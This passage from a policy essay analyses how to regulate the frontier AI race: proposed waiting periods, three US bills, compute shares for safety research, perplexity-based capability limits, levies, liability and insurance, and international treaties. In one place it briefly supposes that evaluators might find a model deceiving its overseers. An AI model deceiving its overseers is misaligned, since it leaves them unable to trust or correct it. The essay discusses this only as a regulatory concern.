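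The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. The law would set it at 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic has started waiting 14 days voluntarily, with an exception for safety and security work. It seems willing to wait several times as long if its rivals must do the same, as the race models predict. Asking for a law is easier than obeying one, but Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. In Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei calls this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

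Anthropic had asked for less in October. A draft bill it circulated privately would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would also have overridden some state laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. The word "imminent" matters a great deal because evaluators might find that a model deceives its overseers without being able to show that anyone is about to get hurt. The November outline refers to "unacceptable" risk and would leave states free to go further in most areas, but it is an essay and doesn't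 have to define its terms as a bill would.

#### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would turn some of these ideas into law. Congress had passed none of them by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

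| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Models must meet government standards before internal or external use |
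| Limits on speed | None | None | The regulator can limit growth in capabilities or in the resources used to develop them |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the common rule on speed in Gan's race model. It would also let the regulator require meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Companies that broke the law would face civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

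The bill's main weakness is its timetable. The government could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. The takeoff in Gan's race model also lasts 18 months, so if a takeoff like that began on the day the bill passed, most of the measures would start as it ended.

The bills also need votes. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte, the original's Republican co-leader, hasn't formally joined it. Maloy is the SAFE AI Act's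 only Republican backer. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but one professor of public affairs told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed.

### Minimum shares for safety research

A law could also control how developers use their computing power. The AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares for customers and for transparent safety research, which would indirectly cap capability research. If customers had to receive 40 per cent and safety research 20 per cent, at most 40 per cent would be left for making models more capable.

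The project also proposes a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe a developer may run each month. This limits how fast the risk builds up, but not the total. At 1 per cent a month, the total reaches 17 per cent over 18 months and 30 per cent over three years. A regulator would also have to estimate a probability that nobody knows how to measure, whereas it can count chips.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra computing power for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. The model has one regulated lab. Like the racing labs in Gan's other paper, the lab starts with 50 per cent of its computing power in capability research and 5 per cent in safety research. The remaining 45 per cent serves customers. This allocation gives a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

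If the computing power comes from customers' share, every new capability still arrives on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, that research slows down. Safety researchers then have more time before each dangerous capability appears, but customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that the lab will release once its capability research is finished.

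Gan compares how much risk each choice removes for the same loss of service. In the baseline, taking computing power from customers removes 0.084 units of cumulative hazard for each unit of lost service. Taking it from capability research removes 0.062 units if all the computing power released at the end can serve customers, and 0.111 if none of it can. The two sources are equally good when customers would end up with 63.5 per cent of the lab's computing power. Above that share, customers would lose so much service from a delay that they do better to give up some service now.

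In the main calculation, customers lose 11.5 per cent of the value of their service during the takeoff. That is enough to cut their share of computing power from 45 per cent to about 35 and raise the safety share from 5 to nearly 15. Nearly tripling the safety share speeds up safety learning by only about 36 per cent, because in this model half of that learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half grows with the square root of the share. The lab does better by spending more of the safety share early, because knowledge gained early reduces every later risk. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 per cent to 51, or from 25 to 14 if the starting risk is lower.

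Taking the computing power from customers weakens the incentive to free-ride, because the lab keeps its place in the race. The lab still loses revenue, and if it acted alone it would also lose customers to competitors with faster service. A rule that applied to all labs would remove that disadvantage.

The conclusion that the computing should come from customers depends on the assumed starting shares. Gan reports that, in one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, taking computing from capability research would sacrifice less than taking it from customers, even if customers could use everything that research released. The estimated benefit also assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. If safety research is less productive than this implies, a minimum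 share will achieve less.

Companies could also meet a minimum share by relabelling capability research as safety research. Cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but they would struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart, and some work is both. The law would have to define the total from which the share is calculated, too. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the alignment of superintelligence, over four years. As the company bought more chips, the pledge covered a shrinking fraction of its computing power.

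### A measure that developers can't game

Rules on capability have a similar problem, because developers will improve whatever the rules don't measure. On the day Amodei's essay was published, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). They suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

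Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and changes smoothly as a model improves, unlike an exam on which every good model eventually scores full marks.

Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan also warned in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that developers could easily game the measure and would shift towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

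Two models can predict an encyclopedia equally well even if one is far better at breaking into computers because its developer trained it with rewards for doing so. A developer that had reached a legal limit on perplexity could therefore stop improving its model's predictions and use the computing power for training with rewards instead. It could even train the model to predict the test passages slightly worse, with little effect on the model's usefulness.

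Kaplan's objection seems to rule out perplexity as the only measure, but not as one of several. Any single measure has gaps. Computing power, for example, is easier to count, but a limit on it gradually becomes less effective as developers find more efficient methods. A regulator could limit several quantities at once, so that a developer that avoided one limit would still be bound by another. The wording of the SAFE AI Act would allow this, since it covers both capabilities and inputs.

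### Levies, subsidies and public research

A government could buy the missing research instead of telling developers how to use their computing power. Who pays greatly affects the three labs, whose stakes are 6, 3 and 1, and the public, whose combined stake is 10. The table shows each party's net gain when the first lab alone buys 36 units, and under three ways of paying for the best level, 400 units.

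| Arrangement | Public | First lab | Second lab | Third lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law, 36 units | 120 | 36 | 36 | 12 |
| Taxpayers pay half and a levy on the labs pays the rest, in proportion to their stakes | 200 | 120 | 60 | 20 |
| Taxpayers subsidise 70 per cent of the price of research | 120 | 120 | 120 | 40 |
| Taxpayers pay for everything | 0 | 240 | 120 | 40 |

The levy benefits everyone, including the labs that used to free-ride, because the public's contribution gets each lab far more research for its money.

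The subsidy pays for the same 400 units, but the labs keep the entire gain and taxpayers are no better or worse off. The second and third labs still pay nothing. If taxpayers cover the whole cost, they are worse off than when the first lab paid for a little research alone. A government might still fund some research directly, because a public institute can publish all its findings and study questions that would embarrass a developer.

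Since labs can understate their stakes, a government might in practice charge for computing power instead. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI, should fund safety research.

Such a tax would also make computing power more expensive, which isn't always good for safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager found that when developers are alike, a higher price improves safety only if performance grows faster with computing power than safety does. Suppose the safety tax *θ* in their formula is 1, and a higher price makes developers halve the computing power they use for both performance and safety. If performance grows with computing power raised to the exponent 0.6, and *α*, the exponent for safety, is 0.4, safety rises by 15 per cent because the weaker systems are easier to control. If the exponents are swapped, safety falls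 by 13 per cent. Nobody has measured these exponents for superintelligence, so the revenue is a better argument for the tax than the higher price.

Subsidies for particular developers are riskier. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising a developer typically makes disaster less likely if it is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often does harm if it is only somewhat more so. A government that subsidised a developer because of its reputation for safety could therefore make the race more dangerous, even if the reputation was deserved.

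### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability makes developers pay after an accident, which gives them a reason to prevent it. The SAFE AI Act would hold them liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Amodei wants to keep the existing law, under which a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care. He doesn't think complying with safety regulation should protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that liability is necessary but not enough.

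One problem with liability is that a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer with assets of 200 has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that would do 1,000 of harm. A precaution that costs 4 would halve that chance. It would prevent 5 of expected harm, so it is worth buying, but it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only 1. The developer would have even less reason to buy it if it hoped for a government rescue.

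Compulsory insurance can correct this. If the developer must insure against the full 1,000 and its premium equals the expected harm, the precaution cuts the premium from 10 to 5, so the developer saves 5 by spending 4. But if the insurer charges every developer the same premium, the precaution does not lower the developer's premium, and the developer has less reason to take it than before. Insurance therefore reduces harm only when the insurer's pricing and monitoring reduce it by more than coverage increases it by encouraging carelessness, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains.

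Trout recommends requiring developers to hold catastrophe cover from a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it insures. The law would bar pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns to insure itself. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.) Nuclear operators already share liability in a similar way under the Price-Anderson Act.

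A mutual could also reduce the shortage of safety research, which Trout attributes partly to large upfront costs and to benefits that spill over to others. Say a research project costs 15 and would halve the accident risk at five developers like the one above. Each would save 5 in premiums, so none would pay for the project alone. A mutual that insured all five would save 25 and could fund the project from their premiums. A law requiring all five to join would in effect force them into a joint venture that, unlike members of SEMATECH, they could not leave to free-ride.

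However, the mutual would have little reason to fund speculative work. If the same project had a one in ten chance of succeeding, its expected saving would be 2.5, and the mutual would turn it down. Much alignment research is this uncertain, and much of its value lies in preventing disasters far larger than any policy would cover. A levy or public money would still have to pay for it.

Amodei prefers fault-based liability, while Trout finds that insurance works best when the developer has to pay whether or not it was at fault, or when the law makes one party responsible for the whole harm. Under a fault-based rule, an insurer has to predict what a court will consider reasonable care in an industry with few settled practices. No-fault liability would avoid that question, but the insurer would still have to price a catastrophe that has never happened.

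### When weak rules backfire

A rule can reduce safety if it lets one company rely on work that the law requires of another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one company that makes a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. The first company chooses how much to spend on safety, and the second then adds more. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

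In a simple version of the model, each unit of final safety earns 2, which the companies split equally, and adding *x* units costs a company *x*²/2. With no regulation, each company adds 1 unit, so the product's safety is 2 and each company earns 1.5.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to sell products with a safety of at least 1.8, which is below the current level of 2. The general developer can then stop spending on safety, because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. The developer's profit rises to 1.8, the specialist's falls to 0.18, and safety falls to 1.8.

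Suppose the regulator instead requires 1.2 from the general developer and 2.4 from the finished product. Each company then adds 1.2 and earns 1.68, more than it did without regulation. Neither would have spent that much alone, because half the extra revenue would have gone to the other, but the rule commits both to spending it. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both companies can improve safety as well as profits.

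The three bills in Congress avoid the worst version of this mistake because they apply to the developers of the most advanced models. The economic model also assumes that customers will pay for safety, which is less likely when a catastrophe would mostly harm other people. But the same thing could happen if a law regulated only an AI model's release and not its training. Developers could neglect safety during training and add filters just before release, which would not prevent the model from causing harm inside the company.

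### Rules that favour incumbents

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that the man calling for a slower AI race runs the company winning it. Karpf wants regulation but doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

Amodei's waiting period would probably hurt the leader most. It applies to models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones, so a company that is catching up might not have to wait. If American companies are only a few months apart, a wait of 60 to 90 days could eliminate most of the leader's advantage. A licensing system such as the MONITOR Act's is more likely to protect large companies, because they can more easily afford the lawyers and tests an application requires. Legislators could reduce this effect by charging fees in proportion to computing power and exempting models well below the frontier.

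Anthropic's October draft is better evidence for Karpf's suspicion than the November essay is. A company that helps write its own regulation can accept a general duty while narrowing the conditions under which the government can enforce it. So it makes more sense to judge a bill by those conditions than by which companies support it.

### Developers in other countries

An American law doesn't bind Chinese developers, so if it slows American companies for long enough, the most dangerous system may come from another country. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If four successive models each had to wait 90 days, and each wait delayed the next model by the same amount, the delays would use up even a twelve-month lead.

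Amodei therefore wants to slow China by other means, including stricter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, a ban on Chinese use of foreign data centres, better security for American models and a crackdown on distillation. These measures could give American companies more time to be careful, but they give Chinese developers no reason to do the same.

A treaty could deter free-riding by penalising countries that stay out. If a country gains 10 from joining an agreement to limit AI development and 12 from staying out while others comply, it stays out. A penalty worth more than 2 reverses the choice. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, works partly by barring its members from trading the chemicals it controls with countries that haven't joined. Members of an AI treaty could similarly deny outsiders advanced chips, data centres and access to their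 best models.

An access penalty influences a country only if joining the treaty would end it. Amodei's export controls would apply however carefully China behaved, so they give China no incentive to comply. The United States could offer to relax some of them in return for inspections, but that would supply chips to a rival that might later break the agreement. The penalty also weakens as the excluded country learns to make its own chips. Inspectors would need a way to check compliance, and Gan cites research on monitoring chips to verify rules about large training runs. So far, the two governments have gone no further than the steps Amodei mentions in a footnote, which are a hotline for reporting incidents and some encouragement of further cooperation.

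### Who pays to enforce

Penalties cost money to impose. A member that stops selling chips to a country outside the treaty loses the sales, while every member gains if the outsider gives in. Each member would therefore like the others to do the punishing. This is called second-order free-riding, and it can undo a treaty even if its written terms are strict. Members could limit it by treating any country that kept trading with outsiders as an outsider too.

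Companies have a similar reason to leave enforcement to others. A chipmaker that investigates a suspicious customer may lose a large order, while everyone the export controls protect shares the benefit. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. According to Hashim and colleagues, Huang said he had been unaware of it. Whatever happened in that case, a government can't rely on sellers to investigate their customers thoroughly.

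Domestic rules need people to apply them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the Commerce Department. In comments on a proposal for compulsory testing, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Taxpayers are a large latent group, so few will notice if Congress passes a strict law and then gives CAISI too little money to apply it.

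Developers could instead pay their own evaluators, which Anthropic's October draft would allow if the payment didn't depend on the results. That condition stops a company from buying a particular verdict, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so private evaluators will soon have plenty of work. But the Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, with only about five frontier labs to examine, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

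Under a levy, developers would pay for testing and inspection, but the regulator would hire and assign the evaluators. If the work cost $250 million a year, five developers of equal size would owe $50 million each. If the law set the charge in proportion to computing power, a small developer would owe much less, and the regulator's budget would grow with the industry it had to inspect.
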